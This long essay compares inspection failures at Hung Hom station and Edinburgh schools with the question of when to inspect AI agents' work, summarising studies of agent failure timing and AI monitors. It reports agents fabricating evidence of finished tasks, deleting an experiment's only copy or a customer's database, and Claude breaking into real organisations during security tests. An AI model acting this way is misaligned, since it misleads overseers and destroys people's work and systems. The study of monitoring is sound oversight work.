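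This is much better evidence than Boehm's curve, and it makes a general hundredfold rule untenable. But it comes from fairly small projects, with a median of six people working for 61 days, and it stops before delivery, so it doesn't cover errors that reach customers. The flat result does contradict earlier studies, which had reported steep increases before delivery too.

All 171 teams were also already practising staged inspection. They used the Team Software Process, which includes personal reviews and group inspections throughout the job, and they removed 44 percent of their errors before coding began. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed the process. Perhaps modern tools make late repairs easy, or perhaps the inspections removed the errors that would have been hard to fix later. The data can't show which explanation is right, because nobody can fix the same error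 both early and late.

A 90th percentile can also miss rare disasters. In the Australian construction records, a third of the cost came from fewer than one event in 200. The table above would look almost the same even if software errors followed this pattern.

For AI agents, I-beam-style multipliers borrowed from the 1970s are no basis for deciding where to stop.

 The cost of a late repair depends on what has happened to the work since the error was made.

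### Four reasons why late repairs cost more

Someone who repairs an old fault may also have to gain access to it, redo work that depends on it, reconstruct lost evidence, and make up for harm the fault has already done.

| | A leaking pipe in a wall | A faulty program | A wrong published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Cutting out and replacing the drywall | Usually cheap, though finding the faulty line may be slow | Cheap if the data and code are public |
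| **Dependent work** | Tiles and cabinets fixed to the wall | Other code that relies on the fault, and records it produced | Later studies and guidelines that build on the result |
| **Lost evidence** | No photographs, and the plumber has moved away | Deleted originals and expired logs | Missing raw data |
| **Harm in the meantime** | Rot and mould | Wrong payments, unwanted emails or stolen data | Patients receive a treatment that doesn't work |

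An error can cost people who had nothing to do with it if their work depends on the faulty work. In GIRI's example, a steel frame is late because a crew had to correct it. The crew's labour and materials are direct costs, while the cladding contractor's delay is an indirect cost. The Australian rework figure of 0.39 percent excludes such indirect costs.

Lost evidence makes a defect harder to learn from as well as harder to repair. AQC tried to match 800,000 French defect records to individual buildings, but could match only 25 percent because addresses were missing or incorrect. It also found no large-scale data on how crews had carried out the work, including whether a technical inspector was present, so nobody can use these records to find out whether inspected buildings had fewer defects.

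Boehm's curve is an example of the same problem in research. Popular sources with more than 14,500 citations between them relied on his book. By the time Menzies and colleagues checked the claim, they could no longer examine the original data, so they could test it only by running a new study.

The harm from a hidden defect depends on how long people use the faulty work. In Australia, Cladding Safety Victoria's *Research Analysis Non cladding Building Defects* (2025) covers 359 buildings that were receiving money to replace combustible cladding. Nearly half had other defects, and nearly 80 percent of those had water-related structural damage. These buildings aren't typical, since they already had one serious fault, but they show how a missing seal can lead to structural repairs. In medicine, Menzies and colleagues cite a review that found 146 practices whose supporting studies were contradicted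 by later trials within ten years, and correcting the published record can't undo the treatment patients received in the meantime.

The four costs also start at different times. Access becomes expensive when the drywall goes up, and evidence can be lost when someone deletes a file. Harm usually begins when people start using the work, and then grows. This may help explain the flat results from the 171 software projects. Before delivery, the code was still easy to open, the programmers were still there, and no customer had used it.

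In the customer database example, the agent destroys the evidence all at once when it deletes the old records, while the harm grows with every marketing email sent after that.

### How long faults survive in AI-written code

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 464,900 issues that AI coding assistants had introduced into real projects and found that 105,364 of them, or 22.7 percent, were still present in the latest version of the code.

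The share did not fall steadily with age. It was 28.2 percent for issues three to six months old and 19.4 percent for those six to nine months old.

These issues include problems that make code harder to maintain, many of which never cause a failure. An issue can also disappear because someone deleted or rewrote the code for another reason. The survival rate therefore doesn't measure how long a serious fault goes unnoticed.

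*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) examined files in which a person later fixed a bug, and checked who had made the last change before the fix. A ratio of 1 would mean that AI changes were as likely as any others to come just before a fix. For three coding agents, the ratio was lower: 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. This is evidence against the idea that agents introduce more bugs than people do, although the last change before a fix isn't always the one that caused the bug.

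*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026) traced bugs to the changes that introduced them and compared agents' changes with people's. It suggests that a decline in such bugs over time could reflect better models or more experienced reviewers. Detection lag could also produce a decline, because people have had the least time to find faults in the newest code, as with the newest apartment buildings.

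## Why do mandatory inspections still miss defects?

A hold point helps only if someone inspects the work, notices what is wrong and gets it corrected. Public inquiries in Hong Kong and Scotland investigated buildings where this didn't happen. At Hung Hom station, the contract required an inspection before every concrete pour, but workers still poured concrete over badly joined steel bars. At 17 Edinburgh schools, several people could have looked inside the walls before builders closed them, but nobody had the job of doing so.

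### Hung Hom station

MTR Corporation, Hong Kong's railway company, managed the extension of Hung Hom station, and Leighton Contractors (Asia) built it. The core of the extension is an underground concrete box with two horizontal slabs between thick walls. Many of its reinforcing bars meet in couplers, steel sleeves with a thread inside. A worker screws a bar into each end. A bar screwed only partway in can weaken the joint, and nobody can see the joint after the concrete is poured.

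In May 2018, about 18 months after the box was complete, reports circulated that workers had cut the threads off bars. *Final Report of Commission of Inquiry into the Construction Works* (Hartmann and Hansford, 2020) found that workers had cut no more than 2 to 3 percent of the threaded bars. Far more often, workers hadn't screwed the bars in far enough.

The contract set two hold points before a pour. Engineers from both companies inspected the finished steel, and then Leighton's supervisors and MTR's inspectors made a "pre-pour check". Leighton had to request each inspection on a form, which both sides signed if the work passed. In the tunnels and sidings next to the station box, about half of these forms were missing:

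| Location | Inspection | Forms required | Forms missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern approach tunnels | Steel | 64 | 43 | 67% |
| | Pre-pour | 59 | 46 | 78% |
| Southern approach tunnels | Steel | 42 | 19 | 45% |
| | Pre-pour | 44 | 17 | 39% |
| Train sidings | Steel | 659 | 372 | 56% |
| | Pre-pour | 611 | 267 | 44% |

Leighton's engineers found the forms slow to prepare and hard to correct. They began telling MTR by phone or WhatsApp that work was ready, and promised to send the form later. MTR's staff accepted this to avoid delaying the job. Some forms never came, and others came in large batches that MTR's staff had to complete from old notes and photographs. MTR's construction manager knew about the backlog by May 2015 but didn't insist on a form before each inspection. Leighton's project director told the inquiry that Leighton would have put more resources into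 the forms if MTR had refused to inspect without them.

Work may have been inspected even if the form is missing. Auditors used photographs, site diaries and messages to confirm nearly all the essential inspections in the tunnels, though not in the sidings. But Hartmann and Hansford pointed out that a diary entry about a concrete pour doesn't show that an inspector had approved the steel.

Four joints in the northern tunnels had no forms. Three of them connected Leighton's work to another contractor's. The other contractor had installed couplers with tapered threads, but Leighton ordered bars with parallel threads, which went in only two or three turns. The two contractors had met more than 20 times to coordinate their work at this boundary, but the junior engineer who ordered the bars attended none of the meetings. The steel fixers' site supervisor admitted installing bars that he knew didn't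 fit, and testified that Leighton's engineer had told him to do the best he could.

The inquiry tried to find out who had inspected these joints. Leighton's engineer was sure he had inspected them with a particular MTR engineer. That engineer denied it and suggested two colleagues. One of them also denied it, and the other couldn't remember. Hartmann and Hansford concluded that any inspections must have been "perfunctory". Water seeped through one joint within about two weeks of its completion. After attempts to seal it failed, Leighton broke into the concrete at the joints and found bars that weren't properly connected.

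The records of the station box had a different problem, because they described couplers that didn't exist. A design change had replaced many of the couplers between the upper slab and the walls with continuous bars. In June 2018, MTR nevertheless told the government that about 23,500 couplers joined the slab to the walls, and that inspection records showed nothing wrong. Staff had compiled the checklists from site photographs and other indirect evidence, and had marked the nonexistent couplers as correctly installed. The signed checklists were dated more than a year too early, although a note on each one called it a retrospective record.

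### Opening the concrete

To check the joints, MTR had workers open the two slabs at random locations. Technicians used ultrasound to measure how far each bar went into its coupler. The required length was 40 millimetres, but they accepted 37 to allow for measurement error. Of the 183 joints with valid results, 48 (26 percent) failed. In ten of these, someone had cut the bar short or hadn't screwed it in at all.

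A random sample can have a lower failure rate than the whole, so the engineers assumed a rate higher than the sample's when they calculated the strength of the slabs: 36.6 percent for the upper slab and 33.2 percent for the lower one. They assumed 68.3 percent for joints with a coupler connection on both sides of a beam. These figures are deliberately pessimistic because they treat a partly screwed-in bar as having no strength. An expert for MTR disputed them and estimated that 88 percent of one-sided joints and 77 percent of two-sided joints would pass.

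Hartmann and Hansford had concluded in February 2019, while this work was under way, that the box was safe. Its design included much more steel than the loads required. Where the upper slab meets the walls, its load pulls on the steel at the top and squeezes the concrete at the bottom, so the bottom couplers hardly matter there. At the top of the east wall, the design change had replaced more than 80 percent of the couplers in two areas with continuous bars. Nobody had asked the government to approve this change, but it made the connection stronger. During construction, the box had also carried its heaviest load without visible distress.

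Three of the four engineers who gave expert evidence in January 2020 agreed that the box was safe as built. They thought a bar needed only seven threads inside the coupler to be strong enough. The fourth, James Lau, whom the government had engaged, considered the box unsafe without further work. He accepted that partly screwed-in bars could be strong enough, but thought the joints might stretch permanently and let small cracks form. He was also concerned that some vertical steel inside the slabs might be missing. Like the government, he judged safety by the building codes, while the other three asked whether the actual structure could carry its loads.

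By then, MTR was already strengthening parts of the box. All four experts agreed that the box would be safe once that work was done, and Hartmann and Hansford based their final conclusion on that agreement. They didn't decide whether the extra work was necessary.

The inspections had let through so many bad joints that, until the repairs, the station's safety depended on its spare strength. An agent's work may not have a similar reserve. In the customer database example, a million correct records don't help a customer whose record is wrong.

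### Oxgangs Primary School

On the morning of 29 January 2016, after a storm, about nine tonnes of masonry fell from a wall of Oxgangs Primary School in Edinburgh onto a footpath. Children could have been walking there an hour or so later.

The wall had two layers of masonry with a gap between them, and metal ties should have held the layers together. According to the Scottish Parliament's *School infrastructure* (2017), engineers found that the builders had set the layers too far apart. Many of the ties would have been too short to grip the outer layer properly even if the gap had been the right width. The wind that morning wasn't strong enough to bring down a properly built wall.

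Engineers examined only the visible parts of the 16 other schools from the same building programme and advised that the schools were safe to occupy. When they later opened up the walls, they found similar faults. Then contractors repairing Oxgangs discovered that the ties between the masonry and the steel frame were missing too, so a wall could fall into a classroom. The city closed all 17 schools in April, and more than 8,000 pupils had to move. The schools reopened in August, according to The Edinburgh Reporter's *The Cole Report blames poor workmanship for defects in Edinburgh schools* (2017).

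The council commissioned an inquiry led by Professor John Cole, who reported in February 2017. Cole found that routine maintenance couldn't have revealed the faults, because nobody can see wall ties from outside a finished wall. Someone would have had to check them while the bricklayers were working.

The council could have paid for a clerk of works, an inspector who represents the client and visits the site often or stays there all day. Cole told the Scottish Parliament's education committee that legal advisers had discouraged public clients from inspecting, because a client whose staff commented on a wall might share the blame if it failed.

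The city's building standards officers visited the sites, but 37 of their 38 visits to one school, Gracemount High, were about drainage. Their role was to protect the public's interest in compliance with the regulations, not to control the quality of the work for the client. The BBC's *How Edinburgh built unsafe schools* reports that the council assumed the checks were more thorough than they were.

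Architects know what a wall should look like, but on many public projects they work for the contractor, according to Cole's *Building standards compliance and enforcement review*. The contractor can decide how much they inspect, and a confidentiality clause often prevents them from telling the client about bad work. At one of the Edinburgh schools, the architects did notice how the walls were being built and told the main contractor, who they say ignored them.

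That left the builders to check their own work. The contractor wanted a dry interior early, so crews built the inner layer first, which made it harder to fix the ties correctly. The committee also heard that bricklayers were paid by the brick, so they earned less when they spent time on ties. Cole told the committee that builders are most likely to skimp on work that will soon be closed up, because they can get away with it. If so, faults may be more common in the places that later inspections can't reach.

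Supporters of the 30-year contract had expected it to prevent this, since the company that built the schools would also have to maintain them. But the builders sold their shares in the company. By the time it paid for the repairs and lost some of its income from the council, its owners were investors who hadn't built the walls.

Some evidence suggests that a clerk of works would have helped. Edinburgh used its own professionals on later schools and didn't have the same problems there. The Institution of Civil Engineers told the committee that some councils with regular site inspectors had also avoided these problems. These councils may have differed in other ways, such as how they designed their walls. South Lanarkshire put a full-time clerk of works on its school building programme, yet walls collapsed at two schools in its area in January 2012 because of similar faults. It isn't clear whether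 a clerk of works had watched those walls being built.

### How much do inspectors see?

Even an inspector who looks at the work may miss a fault. The Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) was the first comprehensive test of US bridge inspections since national standards took effect in 1971. Forty-nine inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks at seven bridges, using the same information, instructions and tools.

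In a routine inspection, the inspector rates the condition of each main part of a bridge, such as its deck, from 0 to 9. In one study, different inspectors gave the same part as many as five different ratings. The researchers predicted that 95 percent of ratings would fall within two points of the average, but only 68 percent within one. The average itself could also be wrong.

In-depth inspections are meant to find particular defects, such as cracks in welds. The researchers concluded that inspectors who relied on sight alone were unlikely to find these defects. An in-depth inspection might reveal nothing that a routine one would have missed.

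More thorough inspectors were more likely to report weld cracks. Ratings from routine inspections varied with the inspector's eyesight, the light, fear of traffic and how rushed the inspector felt. These are correlations, so they don't prove that giving an inspector more time would produce better ratings.

The results don't give a detection rate for open walls, because bridge inspectors judge how an old structure has aged, while a rough-in inspector checks new work against a drawing and can often measure it. A building department could run a similar test by sending several inspectors, one at a time, to a house with known faults.

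At Hung Hom, inspecting more joints might not have helped much. If 26 percent of the joints were bad and evenly spread, an inspector who measured ten at random would have had a probability of 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or about 95 percent, of finding at least one bad joint. But the inspectors judged each joint by how many threads showed outside the coupler, with a limit of two, instead of measuring it. They worked underground in artificial light, and they couldn't tell if someone had cut a bar's threads before inserting it.

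The inspections also came too late. Each layer of steel partly hid the one beneath it, but the formal inspection took place only after workers had installed all the bars, and the form recorded only the inspection of the top layer. Hartmann and Hansford suggested an additional hold point before the steel goes in, to check that the couplers are exposed and undamaged.

### Too many inspections for one person

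The Insurance Services Office, a US company that grades building departments for insurers, uses a benchmark of ten inspections per inspector per day to judge whether a department has enough staff. In an eight-hour day, this allows 48 minutes for each inspection, including travel and paperwork. The benchmark does not measure how many defects the inspectors find.

Dividing the work among several inspectors can leave gaps. An MTR general manager told the Hung Hom inquiry that each person might have checked no more than 40 or 50 percent of the couplers, but he was confident that the team had checked them all. He would be right if they had agreed who would check which couplers. If two inspectors each choose half the couplers at random, together they cover only 75 percent on average, and five inspectors cover about 97 percent.

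The division of work at Hung Hom was unclear. One MTR engineer who inspected the upper slab testified that he had no formal assignment to check the couplers. A senior inspector said that his superior had told him to leave them to the engineers. A special supervision plan called for Leighton to supervise coupler work full-time and continuously, but many of Leighton's site staff had never heard of it, and the others disagreed about what "continuous" meant.

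### Five ways an inspection can fail

An organisation that finds a defect after an inspection needs to know why the inspection didn't prevent it, because adding inspectors won't fix every cause.

| What went wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Nobody inspected the work | A comparison of required inspections with completed ones, before the next stage starts |
| Someone approved the work from paperwork | A comparison of the record with the work itself or with dated photographs |
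| The inspector had a stake in passing it | A repeat inspection of a random sample by an outsider |
| The inspector looked but missed the defect | A test with known defects |
| Someone found the defect, but nobody corrected it | A list of unresolved findings, checked before work continues |

Skipped inspections are the easiest to discover because someone only has to count the inspections that were done. An accredited laboratory was supposed to test samples from every delivery of steel bars to Hung Hom, but about 4,000 of the 58,000 tonnes went untested. Comparing the delivery records with the test records would have exposed the gap. In Edinburgh, three of the schools opened without a completion certificate, although occupying a new building without one is illegal. Two never received a certificate, and the third received one about seven years after it opened.

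Approvals based on paperwork are harder to spot because the records look complete. At Hung Hom, they came to light because the checklists showed approvals for couplers that weren't there. A company could test for this by adding a nonexistent item to a checklist and seeing whether the inspector approves it.

Records can still be useful if they show the work itself, unlike drawings, which show only where the wall ties should be. South Lanarkshire had photographs of many school walls under construction, so its staff could check the ties without opening the walls. Cole criticised some other councils for responding to the Edinburgh closures with "desk-top reviews" or purely visual checks, according to Scottish Construction Now's *Edinburgh school crisis inquiry chief questions quality of inspections*.

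An inspector with a stake in the result can look at the work and still pass it too easily. Cole notes that contractors who condemn their own work may have to pay for both the repair and the delay. At Hung Hom, the engineering firm Atkins did design work for both MTR and Leighton. It set up two teams, but the same people led both, so one team might have been reluctant to criticise the other's designs. The inquiry found no actual conflict of interest. A high pass rate could mean either that the inspector is lenient or that the work is good. To find out which, an outsider has to inspect some of the same work and compare the results.

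Planting known defects can show how often an inspector misses them. In the customer database example, the company could alter ten records in a test copy and count how many the reviewer reports. This would measure the reviewer's detection rate for that kind of error, but not for errors the company hadn't thought of.

Finding a defect doesn't guarantee a repair. In late 2015, staff at Hung Hom found at least eight cut bars and five or six intact ones that workers hadn't connected. Workers corrected most of them, but couldn't connect three of the unconnected bars, which were in a lower layer, before the concrete pour. Only one discovery led to a formal defect report, so people on the site lost a chance to learn from the earliest cases. In Scotland, three school walls had collapsed in January 2012 for the same reasons as the wall at Oxgangs, but the collapses didn't lead to checks of schools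 across the country.

A finding has to reach someone who can stop the work. The Edinburgh architects reported their concern only to the contractor, who had a schedule to keep.

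## When do an agent's errors set in, and when do they show?

An inspector who can stop the work still has to arrive in time. At Hung Hom, the formal inspection came after the upper layers of steel had partly hidden the lower ones. To decide when to inspect an agent's work, a company needs to know how early errors usually begin and how soon anyone could notice them.

Zhao and colleagues collected the most detailed figures on when agents' errors set in and when they show. Their agents worked on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks such as building a website or setting up a shared folder. An automatic test checks the computer at the end, and intermediate steps earn no credit. The researchers combined seven AI models with three scaffolds, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. This produced 1,794 complete runs of 89 tasks, of which 1,184 failed.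 Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the failed runs, and two people then read each one and settled its labels.

### Three time stamps

The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run: the decisive error, lock-in (after which nobody saw the agent recover) and the first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message. This sign can appear before lock-in, and some runs never produce one.

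The decisive error came at a median of step 7, lock-in at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16. Failed runs lasted a median of 27 steps, so a typical one went wrong about a quarter of the way through.

The recovery window is the number of steps between the decisive error and lock-in. Its median was one step, even though the median error and the median lock-in are five steps apart. (The difference between two medians needn't equal the median difference.) The window was zero steps in 39 percent of failed runs, at least three in 44 percent, and more than ten in about a fifth (239 runs). A reviewer who waits for an error message will often step in after the agent can no longer recover by itself.

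### A website in the wrong directory

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing git repository, a project folder with a recorded history of changes. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked.

By step 6, the run had locked in. Over the next 16 steps, the agent wrote every page of the site in the wrong directory, and no error message appeared. At step 23, it tried to add the pages to the repository, and git returned an error because there was no repository there. This was 21 steps after the original error and 17 after lock-in.

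A reviewer could have found the mistake at step 3 by checking the current directory. Even at step 23, a person could probably have moved the pages to the right place. Lock-in is therefore different from a closing step, since the agent didn't correct its mistake even though the pages were still easy to read and move.

The same mistake would have been worse if the task had been to delete old files. The agent could have destroyed the contents of the wrong directory before git printed any message.

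### Why the decisive errors happened

Zhao and colleagues also classified the cause of each decisive error:

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| False premise: the agent acted on an assumption it hadn't checked | 30.7% |
| Knowledge gap: it didn't know the subject or the tool well enough | 24.0% |
| Neglected requirement: it ignored or forgot an explicit instruction | 14.9% |
| Capability limit: it chose a reasonable method but carried it out badly | 8.8% |
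| Obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misread output | 4.4% |
| Ignored evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| Acted before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

In one example of a false premise, an agent running Gemini had to create a shared folder at a particular location. It tried to use `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and got an error message that `sudo` wasn't installed. The agent wrongly concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder. It created the folder somewhere else, set the access rules there, and checked them. The check found no problem because the rules were correct, but the folder was in the wrong place.

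False premises and neglected requirements together caused 46 percent of the failures. A reviewer could catch many of these by checking the agent's beliefs against the actual state of the computer and its plan against the original request. Knowledge gaps are harder to catch because the reviewer needs the knowledge the agent lacks.

### What agents did after lock-in

Only 18 percent of failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In 24 percent, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps. In others, it repeated the same failed approach or ran checks that could no longer change the result.

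In 26 percent of failed runs, the agent claimed a result or a finished task and backed the claim with false evidence. In 84 percent of these cases, this fabrication began at or after lock-in. The agent's own report is therefore least reliable in some of the runs that most need inspection.

The last step of a failed run can look fine even if the agent fabricated nothing. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people label the individual steps of agents' coding and terminal runs. About 84 percent of the failed runs ended on a step that was correct on its own, so a reviewer who looked only at that step would have had no reason to object.

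### Can a monitor catch a failing run?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether an AI monitor could recognise lock-in while a run was still under way. They took 600 runs, half of which had failed, and cut them off at various points. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the steps up to the cut and asked it whether the run had already locked in.

When the detector raised an alarm, it was right 82 percent of the time. But it caught only 18.2 percent of failures when given just the task's name, and 28.8 percent when also given the task's main requirements. In both conditions, it flagged fewer than 9 percent of failures before lock-in.

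The requirements improved detection most for errors that leave the agent's behaviour looking normal. The detection rate rose from 3 to 22 percent for neglected requirements and from 15 to 32 percent for false premises. It barely changed for obstacles in the environment (38 to 42 percent), because the agent's behaviour already showed that something was wrong.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of a run a program must see to predict failure. It scores the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The paper sets 0.70 as the threshold for a useful warning.

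| Share of the run seen | Coding, all features | Coding, run size only | Customer service, all features | Customer service, run size only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.808 | 0.794 | 0.635 | 0.621 |
| 50% | 0.810 | 0.813 | 0.628 | 0.612 |
| 75% | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.643 | 0.633 |
| 100% | 0.814 | 0.824 | 0.665 | 0.629 |

The coding result is weak evidence that failures can be predicted early, even though a quarter of the run was enough to pass the bar. A program given only the length of the run did almost as well, because the failed coding runs in this collection tended to be shorter. A quarter of a 20-step run is 5 steps and a quarter of a 60-step run is 15, so the number of steps in the first quarter reveals the full length, which a live monitor doesn't have. In customer service, where agents handled retail and airline requests, no method reached 0.70 even with the whole run.

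High scores are also suspect because a program can earn them merely by recognising hard tasks, as *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) showed. One agent fixed one software bug in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A program that gives every attempt at the first bug the same risk score, and every attempt at the second the same higher score, reaches an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs without looking at any of them, but it can't predict which attempts at either bug will fail.

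The early signal almost disappeared in comparisons limited to attempts at the same task by the same model. In a collection of 80,036 coding runs, the AUROC was 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five and 0.65 after twenty. In another collection of 67,074 runs, it stayed at about 0.50 through twenty turns. In a simulation with a fixed computing budget, abandoning runs early became worthwhile only at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

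Asking an agent how confident it is doesn't reliably catch failures early either. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), an agent searched the web for answers to hard questions. Halfway through, its stated confidence predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.560, compared with 0.680 for a separate AI monitor. Once the work was finished, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.933 against 0.806.

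These results are evidence against relying on an alarm to decide when to stop an agent. They are less relevant to planned inspections, because a reviewer at a planned stop can run commands and examine files, while these monitors mostly had to judge from the record of the run.

### Testing hindsight by restarting the agent

Annotators working in hindsight can mislabel where a run failed, because they never see what would have happened if the agent had continued differently. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this by taking failed attempts to fix real software bugs, rebuilding the computer's state after a given step, and letting the agent continue from there, usually 8 to 32 times.

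The share of these continuations that succeed estimates V(t), the agent's chance of success after step t. The damage done at step t is then V(t − 1) − V(t). In one run, a file search at step 6 did not harm the files, but it misled the agent into looking at the wrong part of a program. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before the search and in none of 32 from just after it.

The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from 2026. In its 47 failed runs, the largest drop in its chance of success came a median of 28 percent of the way through, close to the quarter that Zhao and colleagues found with older models. In 35 of those runs, the drop came at or before the agent's first edit. A median of 6 steps after the drop, the agent reached a point of no return, where the researchers could be 95 percent confident that its chance of success was below 15 percent.

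But in 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for as much as half of the loss, and the agent's chances fell over several steps. Rahman and colleagues likewise found no single decisive mistake in about 43 percent of failed runs. An inspection at one early step can't catch all of a failure that builds up gradually.

Shen and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to mark the first mistake in each failed run. At 66 percent of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success didn't fall. Only 7 of 188 answers matched the step with the largest drop. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 marked steps that the researchers tested.

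This doesn't directly test the labels of Zhao and colleagues, whose annotators worked on other tasks and looked for the decisive error rather than the first mistake. But it suggests that a label such as "step 7" should be treated as a rough location. Restarting also has limits. The researchers could use only 21 of their 150 tasks, because the agent nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed on most of the others. Some of the late losses also came from the agent running out of steps.

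### Do errors begin early in other work and newer models?

Rahman and colleagues looked for the first mistake in three kinds of work and found that it didn't always come early. In failed terminal runs, the median first mistake came at step 7, and the median run length was 24 steps. In biology data analysis, the medians were step 2.5 and 9.5 steps. In software repair, they were step 14 and 23 steps, which puts the first mistake more than halfway through. The terminal result isn't independent support for Zhao and colleagues, because both teams used the same public collection of runs.

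The late figure for software repair seems to conflict with the restart experiment, which also used software repair. This may be partly because Rahman and colleagues counted only decisions that changed something, not the reading of files, while Shen and colleagues found that the agent's chances of success usually fell while it was still reading. An agent could adopt a wrong idea at step 6 and make its first countable mistake at step 14, when it edits the code.

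*When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) also found that the few turns highly relevant to a failure tended to come late, across several sets of conversations and agent runs. The failure may have begun earlier and only become apparent in those turns, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every job goes wrong at the start.

The results may also depend on the models. Zhao and colleagues began collecting runs in May 2025 and used models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed between 19 and 45 percent of the tasks, depending on the scaffold. Rahman and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 later passed 81.8 percent of a newer version of the benchmark. Stronger models may make fewer false assumptions or notice them sooner, and their remaining failures may differ in kind.

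There seem to be no comparable measurements for the strongest agents of late 2026. The restart experiment is the nearest substitute, but it used two fairly small open-weight models. Runs in these studies had a few hundred steps at most, so they may not represent a job that takes an agent several days. Zhao and colleagues also left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally.

### Most successful runs contain errors too

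A run can still succeed after an early error. Zhao and colleagues found that 71 percent of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, usually within about five steps. Error signals appeared about as often in successful runs as in failed ones, but the agent responded to at least one signal in 92 percent of successful runs, compared with 37 percent of failed runs before lock-in.

Recovery also depends on what the agent is working on. In the software repair runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents solved the task 72 percent of the time after a first mistake. They usually didn't notice the mistake by reasoning alone, but failing tests alerted them to it. In terminal work, where the feedback was poorer, they solved the task only 19 percent of the time after a first mistake. Early inspection therefore adds less where good tests run throughout the job.

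A reviewer who stops the agent at every apparent mistake would interrupt a lot of sound work. In the restart experiment, the two newest OpenAI judges each flagged a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting the agent wherever these judges flagged a mistake would have lowered its success rate.

### Checking assumptions before the agent builds on them

A reviewer who stops the agent only before irreversible actions can still prevent an early error from doing permanent harm, but by then the agent may have spent hours on work that depends on the error. In house construction, the footing inspection avoids this problem. St. Mary's County checks the footing's position on the lot before the builder pours the concrete, because good construction afterward would not make up for putting the house in the wrong place.

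The equivalent for an agent would be to stop after it has looked around and before it starts to build. The agent would state where it is working, what it thinks the task requires, and what it has assumed. The reviewer would check these statements against the computer and the original request. In the customer database example, someone could ask at this stage what a blank consent field means, before the agent writes the conversion script.

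The reviewer can't rely on the agent's list alone. In the website example, the agent would have mistakenly stated that it was inside the repository, so someone has to check the directory itself. The reviewer also needs the full requirements, since an AI monitor caught more errors when it had them.

None of these studies tested such a stop. The closest evidence is a follow-up in which Shen and colleagues replaced each of 30 failed runs, after an average of seven steps, with eight fresh attempts. These succeeded 39 percent of the time, against an estimated 26 percent if the agent had carried on. But the researchers knew where to restart only because they had already rerun each failure hundreds of times, which nobody can do during a live job.

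Early checks also can't replace later ones. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost, yet the run counted as solved. A review of the agent's assumptions at the start might well have found nothing wrong, because the disk wasn't full yet.

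## Which steps in code, infrastructure and research hide an error or make it permanent?

Like construction, software work can include steps that hide an error or make it permanent. These steps may be easy to overlook because programmers keep almost everything, and version control lets them restore an old version of a project with one command.

This objection is right for much ordinary code. The repair times that Menzies and colleagues measured hardly rose between the first review and system testing, perhaps because the code was still easy to reopen. The objection fails when nobody has time to read what the computer has stored, or when an action has effects that the stored history doesn't cover.

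### Stored work that nobody reads

On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began searching its records of security tests for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had found three break-ins at real organisations by the next day, the earliest from April. The evidence had been on file for up to three months before anyone looked for it.

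Even then, the search missed some records. Anthropic had used AI agents to scan about 141,000 runs, but in August it came across another set, which included a fourth break-in from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a second look by Claude. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to spend one minute on each of these.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. If the same people had to review all of it in the same amount of time, each line would get an eighth of the attention.

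A version history also covers only what someone has put in it. A git repository usually holds a program's code, but not the customers' records, the payments the program has made or the copies other people have installed. An agent with enough access can also delete the history.

### Code

An interface is the set of commands and data formats that other programs use to work with a piece of software. Suppose an agent writes a payment service that reports prices in cents, and six teams then write programs that use it. If the agent later switches the service to dollars, prices in all six programs will be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Each new user makes the interface harder to change, even though everyone can still see how it works after release. Before the release, a reviewer could write a short program that uses the interface and check that the names, units and error messages mean what a newcomer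 would expect.

Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software, let programs delete a storage volume (a virtual disk) immediately with one command, while people who used its website had 48 hours to change their minds. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains that customers' automated scripts relied on commands running as soon as they were sent. Railway gave programs the same 48-hour delay only after an agent deleted a customer's database.

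Merging a change means adding it to the version that the whole team works from. A very large merge hides errors because few people will read it. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 100 hours for a change of 40,000 lines. One command can reverse the merge on the first day, but after a month, reversing it may break other work that the team has built on top of it. It is easier to review each piece when the agent finishes it, then stop before the merge to check how the pieces fit together.

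### The package that Claude uploaded

Publishing a package puts code in a public registry, from which other people's computers install it. The author can withdraw a bad package, but can't reach the computers that have already run it.

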